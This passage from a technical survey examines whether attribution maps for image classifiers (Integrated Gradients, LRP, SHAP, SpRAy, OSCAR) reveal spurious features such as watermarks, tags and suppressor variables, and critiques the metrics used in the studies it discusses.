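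It is also uncertain how much of this attribution is false. The watermark somewhat disturbed the absent networks, so the balanced ones are the better test. Even for those, a stable AUROC shows only that the watermark didn't make the ranking of pictures worse. Clark and colleagues had both versions of every picture, so they could have measured reliance directly by reporting how much each output changed when they added the watermark.

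### Pixel values and the inverted colour code

Computers usually store black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed this encoding and trained new networks, which classified the pictures equally well. The reversal doesn't change what a picture shows or how strong its edges are. If attribution depended on what looks striking to a viewer, the maps should have stayed much the same.

With GradientSHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered RIW in every setting. With Integrated Gradients, RIW also fell in the tied and balanced networks but did not visibly change in the absent ones.

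The formulas explain most of this. The watermark raises a mid-grey pixel's value from 0.5 to about 0.85. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its value, so if the gradients are equal, the watermarked pixel gets 1.7 times as much attribution as an unmarked neighbour. In the reversed code, the watermarked pixel has the value 0.15 and its neighbour 0.5, so the watermarked pixel gets 0.3 times as much. The epsilon rule and GradientSHAP with a zero baseline also multiply by the pixel value. For these three methods, the effect depends on which colour has the larger number, so "salience" is a misleading name for it. A different baseline might remove much of the effect from Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP.

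Deconvnet and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark more attribution after the reversal, as the Laplace filter did, so edges or other local structure are a better explanation for them. (The paper is inconsistent on whether this holds for the alpha-beta rule in the balanced setting.)

The lightness experiment, described earlier with its darkened animals and lightened vehicles, used 15,000 pictures of each. In its balanced setting, a quarter of each class was darker than normal and a quarter lighter. A mask cannot isolate a lightness bias, so Clark and colleagues fed the networks hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. They then divided the attribution to the lightness channel by the average attribution over the three channels and called the result *relative importance on lightness* (RIL).

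| Method | Effect of the watermark on RIW, inverted code | RIL in the lightness experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | higher | slightly higher for both dark and light pictures, but only in tied networks |
| Integrated Gradients | lower, or unchanged in absent networks | higher for light pictures, lower for dark ones, in all settings |
| GradientSHAP | lower | same |
| LRP, epsilon rule | lower | same |
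| LRP, alpha-beta rule | higher | same, with the widest gap in tied networks |

Multiplying by the input value probably matters again, because the average lightness is about 0.33 in the darkened pictures and 0.67 in the lightened ones. Deconvnet, which does not multiply by the input, was the only method that responded to lightness in the tied networks but not in the others.

The tied lightness networks relied on their bias more heavily than the tied watermark networks did, as their larger fall in AUROC showed, yet most methods' maps still depended far more on the brightness of the test picture than on how the network was trained. This helps answer the objection that even a perfect map of a tied watermark network might show only a modest increase, because the watermark predicted the animal correctly only 80% of the time.

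### What the absolute values hide

Both experiments discard the sign of every score, which matters for methods that satisfy completeness. Suppose a watermark has four pixels. Their scores for "dog" are 2, −2, 2 and −2 in a balanced network, and 3, −1, 3 and −1 in a tied one. The average absolute score is 2 in both, so the RIW would be the same if the rest of the map were too. But the signed scores add up to 0 in the balanced network and 4 in the tied one, so their sum shows the difference the evaluator is looking for.

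Integrated Gradients gives a pixel nonzero attribution only if the output responds to that pixel somewhere on the path from the baseline. The high RIW of the balanced networks therefore means that their outputs respond to individual watermark pixels. It is not known whether those responses cancel out, but summing the signed scores could answer this with little work, since the code is public. An evaluator could also use the picture without the watermark as the baseline. The scores on the watermark would then add up to exactly f(picture with the watermark) − f(picture without it), although one can measure that difference without computing a map.

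The study did not test Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. Neither multiplies its final map by the pixel values, so the effect of the colour code may not apply to them, but their maps could still highlight edges. The study used a single network design with three convolutional layers, and default settings for every method. No other group appears to have published a reply or a replication by early December 2026.

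### The watermark and the ball

In the cat-and-ball experiment, Schaaf and colleagues' reference networks gave the ball an RMA of only about 0.05 to 0.1. This may be consistent with the watermark results, because RMA does not adjust for area. If the enlarged mask around the ball covered 5% of the picture, those scores would correspond to an RIW of 1 to 2, no lower than for many of the watermarks. The two experiments do conflict on biased networks. At the same mask size, the biased networks' RMA of 0.3 to 0.8 for the ball would correspond to an RIW of 6 to 16, far above the reference networks, whereas tying the watermark to dogs hardly raised its RIW.

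Several differences in design could explain this. The ball appeared with every cat and no dog, which probably made the networks rely on it more than they would have with an 80/20 split. The ball was also a separate object that never overlapped the cat, while the watermark shared its pixels with the image beneath it. Schaaf and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which includes balls, while Clark and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. Squaring the scores of Integrated Gradients and LRP also exaggerated the peaks in Schaaf and colleagues' maps. Novelty can't explain the gap, because Schaaf and colleagues' reference networks had never seen the ball in the cat-and-dog training pictures, just as the absent networks had never seen the watermark, and this should have made the ball more prominent in the reference maps.

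To decide between these explanations, researchers could plant both features in the same photographs and train the same network designs on each, with and without pretraining. They would vary the feature's link to the label (50/50, 80/20 and 100/0) separately from its contrast with its surroundings, and measure reliance as the change in output when they remove the feature. If attribution follows what the network has learned, RIW should rise with reliance at every level of contrast. If it follows salience, RIW should rise with contrast and stay nearly flat as reliance grows. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (2026) offers a finer measure of reliance. It darkens an animal's fur or the background in small steps and tracks the output of three cat-and-dog networks, one unbiased and two with opposite fur-colour biases.

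*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) describes a test in which any attribution to certain regions must be false. The test joins pictures into a grid and gives each picture its own classification head, which the other pictures cannot influence. Adding a bright watermark to one of the other pictures would show whether Grad-CAM or Score-CAM highlights a feature only because it stands out. The test is too easy for Integrated Gradients, because a pixel with no influence has a gradient of zero and so gets no attribution.

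### Features that cancel noise

A *suppressor* has no link to the label but helps a classifier remove interference from other features. In a simplified medical example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), fasting blood sugar is about 85 in a healthy person and 125 in a person with diabetes, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast adds 0.4. A reading of 125 indicates diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but a healthy person who ate 100 grams would have the same reading. A doctor therefore needs to know what the patient ate to interpret the reading, even though breakfast doesn't predict who has diabetes.

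The same thing can happen with two pixels. Let z be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let η be the lighting, which is unrelated to the animal. One pixel lies on the animal and has the value x₁ = z + η. The other lies on the background and has the value x₂ = η. If η has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sign of x₁ alone identifies the animal 84% of the time, and x₂ alone is no better than guessing. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so the difference between the pixels always identifies the animal. The best linear classifier therefore has to give the background pixel a weight of −1.

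For two pictures of dogs, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives these attributions:

| Lighting η | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second picture, all the attribution falls on a background pixel unrelated to dogs. LRP with the epsilon rule and a negligible ε gives the same numbers.

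Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The ratio of the best weights is then w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the informative feature, so keeping only the highest-scoring features would not remove it. They found that gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and standard LRP all give the suppressor a score. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear classifier, but the correct formula also gives the suppressor a score unless its value equals the baseline.)

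These cases are deliberately simple. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on maps in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. In the watermark study, suppression was not the main cause of attribution to the watermark, because that attribution was lowest in the balanced networks, where subtracting the watermark would have helped classification.

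### Tetris shapes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested whether suppressors also mislead maps of non-linear networks. Its images show T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris pieces on three kinds of 64 × 64 pixel background: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values; and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside the piece reveals much of the noise under the piece, which a network can then subtract.

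The first of the four tasks, called linear, added one piece to the background, either a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner. The second multiplied the piece with the background, and the third moved and rotated the piece at random. In the fourth, called XOR, every picture contained both pieces, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether both were brighter or darker alike.

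The researchers scored sixteen methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM (a combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM), but not plain Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest in the task where the piece could be anywhere, when methods were scored by the share of attribution inside the piece. On smoothed noise, a Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the methods in that task and in the XOR task. Networks of different designs that solved the same task could also produce very different maps.

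Suppressors may not fully explain why the maps did worse on smoothed noise. The researchers adjusted the strength of the piece for each background so that the networks would reach at least 80% accuracy. In the task with moving pieces, the piece had a weight of 0.575 on white noise but 0.375 on smoothed noise, which made it fainter. Only the XOR task used the same weight on both backgrounds.

In a follow-up, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues removed the correlations between pixels before training new networks on a smaller, 8 × 8 version of the pictures. Three of the five ways they removed the correlations brought the average scores almost back to the white-noise level. This fits the suppressor explanation, but the transformation can also make the piece stand out more, and the improvement varied between attribution methods. The transformation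 also can't help an evaluator examine a classifier that is already trained.

### A mistake or a true report

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) treat attribution to a suppressor as an error for most intended purposes. They require a method to have the *statistical association property*: if it marks feature xⱼ as important, then xⱼ and the label y must not be statistically independent. In the two-pixel example, x₂ and z are independent, so a method that marks x₂ fails. The property is a minimum requirement, because both genuine and spurious signs of the class can be associated with the label. A person would still have to decide which kind a map has marked.

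However, the classifier does compute its output from x₂, so a map that left x₂ out would misdescribe the calculation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right kind of attribution depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the corresponding choice for Shapley values. The *interventional* version measures how forcing a feature to its baseline value would change the prediction, and the *conditional* version measures how learning the feature's value changes the expected prediction. The paper recommends the interventional version for debugging.

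Using conditional Shapley values does not fully remove the attribution to the suppressor. For the second dog, the interventional values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The conditional values are ½ each, because x₂ is uninformative alone but determines the answer once x₁ is known.

Much of the dispute over bias detection is about what "removing the feature" means. In the second picture, setting only the background pixel to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so the classifier seems to rely on that pixel. Removing the unusual lighting from the whole scene changes x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, and the output stays at 1. An evaluator who suspects a watermark wants to know what happens when the whole watermark is removed, including the part that covers the animal. By that standard, a map that marks a pure suppressor gives a false alarm, even if it describes the network's arithmetic correctly. Haufe and colleagues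 accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know the effect of removing x₂ alone, since deleting it would reduce accuracy from 100% to 84%.

Relying on a suppressor can also make a classifier fail after deployment. If the lamp later lights only the animal, x₂ no longer contains the noise and accuracy again drops to 84%. This isn't a dataset bias as defined earlier, because x₂ never had a link to the label, but a developer might still want to know about it.

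Some methods give the suppressor no importance. The *Pattern* method scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. It needs data as well as the classifier, because the noise shared by the two pixels can't be identified from the weights alone. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach beyond linear classifiers.

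However, Martin and Haufe point out that testing features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. In the XOR task in *XAI-TRIS*, for example, each piece is bright as often as it is dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Read strictly, the association property would rule out every pixel that is useful for the task. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that evaluates features together without attributing importance to suppressors like breakfast, but it requires a causal diagram of how the features and the label arise, which evaluators rarely have for the pixels of a photograph.

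## Searching for a bias nobody has named in advance

Scoring a map against a mask requires knowing which feature to look for, and an evaluator who receives a finished classifier often doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who doesn't know that the network she is checking, which grades knee arthritis, relies on a hospital tag. They tested whether attribution maps would alert her and concluded that the maps probably would not. Other researchers have since found that the maps contain more information about hidden biases than people can see, and have tried to extract it by pooling maps from many pictures.

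### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on 12,282 hand X-rays in five age groups, 5,778 knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and pictures of ten dog breeds. In each task, they linked the tag, stripes or blur described earlier to one class, and used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the feature. They computed gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and Guided Backpropagation. The study doesn't cover Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or LRP.

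All their measures use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare two maps:

| Measure | First map | Second map | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | biased model, picture with the feature | ideal map that marks only the feature | high |
| CCM (cause for concern) | biased model, picture without the feature | normal model, same picture | low |
| FAM (false alarm) | normal model, picture with the feature | biased model, same picture | low |
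| FAM-GT | normal model, picture with the feature | ideal map that marks only the feature | low |

They read an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The averages for the hand X-rays were:

| Method | K-SSD, tag | CCM, tag | FAM, tag | K-SSD, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
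| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Every method marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture, but none marked the blur. Guided Backpropagation had the best K-SSD for the tag. It had the worst CCM and FAM because its maps changed least between the biased and the normal model.

A high K-SSD is useful only if a normal model's map of the same tagged picture looks different. Subtracting FAM-GT from K-SSD shows how much closer the biased model's maps were to the ideal one:

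| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

For Integrated Gradients on dogs, the scores were 0.79 for the biased models and 0.77 for the normal ones. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it, as with the watermark in the cat and dog pictures.

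Part of this may come from SSIM itself. It compares two maps A and B in small windows, using their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. If both windows are blank, only the constants remain and the result is 1. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, so if the tag touches 5% of the windows, a completely blank map would score at least 0.95. A method with faint, sparse maps can therefore get a high K-SSD without finding the tag.

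### What a low cause-for-concern score means

CCM covers the case where none of the pictures the engineer opens has the tag. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the biased model's maps look like a normal model's maps, nothing will alert her to the bias. They conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown tag, even though Integrated Gradients scored 0.35, which is in their range for weak similarity and so should count in the method's favor.

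The conclusion is plausible, but a low CCM doesn't establish it. The engineer has only one model, so she can't compute CCM. She sees a hand with some attribution on the bones, and she can't know that a normal model would have produced a different pattern.

Even a second model would not be enough to show that the tag caused the low CCM, because two normal networks that start from different random weights can also produce different maps. If their similarity were also around 0.35, the low CCM would reflect ordinary variation between networks rather than the tag. The study trained five networks for each condition, so this comparison was possible, but the published tables do not include it.

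Adebayo and colleagues also found that FAM was usually higher than CCM, and infer that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to real warnings. This doesn't follow either, because FAM compares maps of pictures that contain the tag, and any method that responds to sharp edges will make those maps more alike.

Their practical advice is sounder. To confirm that a classifier relies on a visible feature, the evaluator needs a map of a picture that contains the feature, computed for the class linked to that feature. For example, if the network associates a tag with "pre-puberty", a map computed for "adult" may not show the tag on a tagged hand.

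### How people judged the classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group knew that the classifier might rely on spurious features, and the other did not. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

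| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Biased model, not warned | Biased model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

*TCAV* measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, such as pictures with a tag. It was the only method that led people to reject the biased model, and it did so only when they had been warned. This fits how TCAV works, since someone must choose the tag as a concept before TCAV can test it.

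Without a warning, the SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the biased model to 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. But a 3 is neutral, and few companies would withdraw a product over a neutral rating. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad medians. Participants did not see Integrated Gradients maps, so the study's evidence about that method comes only from the similarity scores.

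### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that SSIM values are hard to interpret. They tested the measures on artificial maps, including perfect ones and pure noise. The CCM was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise, and even the noise had a K-SSD of 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found an SSIM close to zero for pairs of random images. The difference is most likely due to the scale of the noise, because faint noise barely affects the SSIM when c₁ and c₂ are larger than the noise's variance. Whatever the cause, an SSIM score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random map computed in the same way.

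Cardozo and colleagues replace the similarity score with a detection task:

1. Train 100 biased and 100 normal networks from different random starting weights.
2. Compute maps with 70 networks of each kind, and label each map "biased" or "normal".
3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to predict this label from the map alone.
4. Test the detector on new pictures and maps from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*.

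A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. Information theory sets a lower limit on any detector's average loss. If half the maps come from biased networks, that limit is 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the maps from biased and unbiased networks. D is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real detectors don't reach this limit and their loss has no upper limit, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

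Researchers tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of simple shapes, dSprites (2D) and 3dshapes (rendered in 3D). The planted feature was a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the entire picture.

| Pictures | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
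| other classes, without the feature | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The pictures in the last row neither contained the planted feature nor belonged to the class linked to it, and the researchers saw no obvious sign of the bias in the maps. Yet on 3dshapes the detector almost always correctly classified the network as biased or unbiased from a single map.

The engineer would have to know the bias already to build this detector's training set, which consisted of 140 labelled networks in which all the biased ones had the same planted feature. It is also unclear which differences in the maps the detector relies on. A network that can use a stripe may learn less about shapes, which could change its maps throughout. The detector may then be responding to poor shape learning rather than anything specific to the stripe. A useful follow-up would train the detector on networks biased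 towards squares and test it on networks biased towards stripes.

The two studies are compatible because Integrated Gradients maps can contain a strong statistical trace of a bias that a person looking at them won't find.

### Why one map is rarely enough

A map can show a tag only if the evaluator opens a picture that has one. The copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so ten random horse pictures would include a tagged one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the tag were on 1% of the pictures, that probability would fall to 10%. The evaluator would then have to open 299 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing a tag, and she would still have to notice it. Few people will check that many pictures per class in a collection with many classes.

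Several methods therefore compute maps for a whole collection and search them automatically for patterns. They differ mainly in what the evaluator must already know.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), by Lapuschkin and colleagues, requires the fewest assumptions. It groups similar relevance maps so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

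1. **Compute the maps.** Run LRP on every picture of one class.
2. **Shrink them.** Add up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid. This makes the maps the same size and removes fine detail that would make similar maps look different. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. **Build a similarity graph.** Treat each map as a point and link it to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. For the 274 horse test pictures, k is about 6.
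4. **Find the clusters.** Let W be the table of links, with wᵢⱼ = 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and let D hold each map's number of links on its diagonal. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, the *graph Laplacian*. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate clusters.
5. **Inspect the clusters.** Look at typical pictures and maps from each one and decide what the classifier is using.

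Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for a gap between small and large eigenvalues. Take four maps that form two linked pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which indicates two clusters. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two clusters. (For the actual analysis, the researchers used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

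SpRAy separated the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two it was on the copyright tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The neural network's horse maps formed a single group.

Its aeroplane maps, however, had large gaps between eigenvalues, and one of the clusters led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padding shortcut, which they had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The padding was mostly plain blue because aeroplane pictures tend to show sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. This case is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse tag, because they already knew about the tag.

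A person still has to judge whether each cluster SpRAy finds reflects a bias, because a cluster can reflect a legitimate difference, such as side and front views of a horse. SpRAy can also miss a shortcut that the classifier uses in every picture of a class, since all the maps would then look alike and form one cluster.

Another weakness is its dependence on position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* points out that a watermark whose position varies between pictures would produce several clusters instead of one. The two clusters for the horse tag are a small example of this. If a rare watermark could appear anywhere, each cluster might be too small to notice.

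### When the biased group is very small

The April 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in a larger comparison of ways to correct biased classifiers. Many correction methods need *group labels*, which give a picture's class and whether it contains the spurious feature. Researchers usually assume that these labels exist. Delzer and Bender evaluated such methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, on small datasets where very few pictures broke the link between feature and class.

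SpRAy can also be applied to maps from deeper layers of the network, not just pixel maps, and can then separate features that occupy the same pixels. In one example, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. Colour and shape overlap completely in a pixel map, but using the deeper maps, SpRAy found one cluster of zeros that the network classified by colour and another that it classified by shape.

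On harder data, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. The trouble with imbalance may come partly from how SpRAy builds its graph, which links each map to its k nearest neighbours. With 1,000 maps, k is about 7. Each map in a group of five unusual maps has only four possible neighbours within the group, so its remaining links must go to ordinary maps. The group is then no longer separate in the graph, however distinctive its maps are.

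Correction methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. The most consistent was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which needs no group labels and adds edited pictures to the training set to break the spurious link. Bender helped to develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study also found that validation sets contained too few of the unusual pictures to choose reliably between corrected models, so an evaluator who finds a shortcut and tries to correct it may be unable to tell whether the correction worked.

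### Averaging over named parts of the picture

*Segment attribution tables* avoid SpRAy's dependence on position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps* describes how a second network divides each picture into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each part i with mask Mᵢ, the program averages the attribution scores A over its Zᵢ pixels and then takes the absolute value:

|āᵢ| = |(1/Zᵢ) Σ Aₚ over the pixels in Mᵢ|

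Averaging these values over many pictures gives a table of the most important parts, wherever they appear. Taking the absolute value last lets positive and negative scores within a part cancel, unlike in Clark and colleagues' watermark scores.

In the main test, networks learned to tell horses from zebras, and a varying share of the zebra training pictures had a watermark in a random corner. The test pictures came in two versions, one without watermarks and one with a watermark on every picture. The tables, made from LRP maps of the watermarked version, showed a clear influence of the watermark once it appeared on about 15% of the zebra training pictures. Accuracy on the two versions stayed close until that share passed 25%, after which the gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every other picture as a horse.

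All the networks saw the same watermarked test pictures, so the watermark's visibility can't explain why its rank rose with the share of training pictures that carried it. This is more encouraging than the results of Clark and colleagues, whose maps hardly distinguished biased networks from balanced ones. The share of horse pictures that had the copyright tag also falls within the range from 15% to 25%.

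But the researchers included "watermark" in the list of twelve parts they gave the segmentation network, so this was not a search for an unknown bias. Without that entry, the table would have had no row for the watermark. A segmentation network can also divide an image into parts without being given a list, but it may miss a faint mark or have no label for it.

A second test used pictures of people in action, such as climbing on rock walls or diving underwater. The tables ranked the surroundings above the person in five of six cases, even for a network whose training data included other settings. The person ranked higher for the less biased network, so the tables were more informative for comparing two networks than for judging one alone.

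### Comparing region ranks across three models

Sometimes an evaluator can name a group of pictures but not the visual feature that gives it away. A hospital may suspect, for instance, that a classifier for chest X-rays uses the patient's sex without knowing what in the image reveals it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method for this case, called OSCAR. It needs three models:

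- the *test model*, which the evaluator wants to check;
- the *baseline model*, which does the same task but learned from data balanced by sex;
- the *attribute model*, which predicts sex from the same pictures.

The program computes maps for all three, using Grad-CAM by default, and divides each map into regions. It ranks the regions within each picture by average attribution and takes the median rank of each region over all pictures. If the test model relies on signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's. Some resemblance is harmless, since both may focus on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore computes a *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the baseline model's ranking can explain:

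ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models. If r_TA = 0.6, r_TB = 0.5 and r_AB = 0.4, then ρ = 0.4/√(0.75 × 0.84) ≈ 0.50, so most of the resemblance between the test and attribute models remains.

Achara and colleagues built strongly biased test models for three tasks. Hair colour in photographs of faces was linked to gender, while fluid around the lungs in X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans were linked to sex. In the face and X-ray tasks, only 50 of 10,000 training pictures broke the link. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers added more pictures that broke the link, the correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. The method therefore responds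 to the strength of the bias and not only to the presence of men and women in the pictures.

The study also shows that finding gender information inside a network isn't enough to establish bias. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of both face models, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the biased model and 0.97 for the balanced one, yet the biased model did much worse on its weakest group.

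The p-values deserve less weight than the correlations. The researchers calculated them by shuffling regions at random 10,000 times. A 224 × 224 picture divided into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels has 196 regions, but Grad-CAM on a ResNet50 has only 49 cells. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar scores, and shuffling them separately makes a chance correlation look less likely than it is.

To check that the regions mattered, Achara and colleagues weakened the internal features in regions tied to the attribute and strengthened those tied to the task. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups formed by label and attribute:

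| Task and network | Unchanged | OSCAR regions | Randomly shifted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Lung fluid, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Lung fluid, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that OSCAR located the shortcut in the face pictures, where gender shows mostly in the lower part of the face. The X-ray results are much weaker. Signs of sex may be spread across an X-ray, for instance through the shadow of breast tissue, and the fluid has no fixed location.

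OSCAR needs a label for the attribute on every training picture and enough data to train a balanced model. An evaluator with those labels can already discover the bias by comparing accuracy between groups. OSCAR also shows where in the pictures the bias lies, provided that they are roughly aligned.

### Several shortcuts in one collection

A median over the whole collection can hide a shortcut that appears in only some pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the partial correlation separately for each picture. They record how much each region adds to it and do the same for the regions that the test model shares with the baseline model. They then use a program to express these region maps as mixtures of eight recurring patterns, which they call *shortcut groups*.

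They tested this on faces, chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from different medical centres and skin lesions from two sources, with both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In one group of face pictures, the test model misclassified nine of the ten most typical examples. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, a combination that was rare in training. The groups also helped to find errors in new pictures, where the 20% with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors across the datasets and networks.

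Masking parts of the pictures gave mixed evidence about the regions. For the ResNet50 on bird pictures, masking the regions tied to the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Masking the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points but widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 1.7 points. If those regions had held most of the shortcut, masking them should have narrowed the gap.

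Changing the network's internal features worked better. In the vision transformer, weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions reduced the gap from 36.9 to about 24 points for X-rays and from 41.6 to about 32 for birds. After five rounds, the gap had shrunk by 20.3 points for X-rays and 17.7 for birds, but only by about 6.5 for tissue samples and skin lesions.

A bright region on the maps may be one that neither the test model nor the attribute model relies on, because a region adds to the correlation when both models rank it lower than the baseline model would suggest, as well as when both rank it higher. The method also examines only one named attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest using other tools to find candidate attributes among a model's errors, and then testing each in turn.

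### Features that are absent or have no location

Pooling maps cannot reveal a feature that none of the inspected pictures contain. Bacha and George used a planted red patch to show that tracing predictions back to the training pictures can reveal such a feature.

Adebayo and colleagues had tried a coarser version of this idea, ranking whole training pictures by their influence on a prediction. When the test picture had the tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures for the biased model had it too. But the evaluator first had to choose a tagged test picture. Tracing a prediction to a region rather than a whole picture at least shows the viewer where to look.

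Other biases have no specific location in the image. A camera or scanner, for example, leaves slight traces of noise, colour and compression across the whole of every picture. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Even an accurate map of such a network might not lead a radiologist to suspect the scanner, because the attribution could be spread evenly or follow the outline of the bone, where the traces happen to be easiest to measure.

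Networks learn these traces easily. In the 2026 study by Achara and colleagues, networks identified the source of a skin picture with 99% accuracy and the group of medical centres a tissue sample came from with 91%. Weakening only the shortcut regions did not reliably narrow the gap between groups on either dataset, probably because staining, resolution and colour calibration affect the whole picture.

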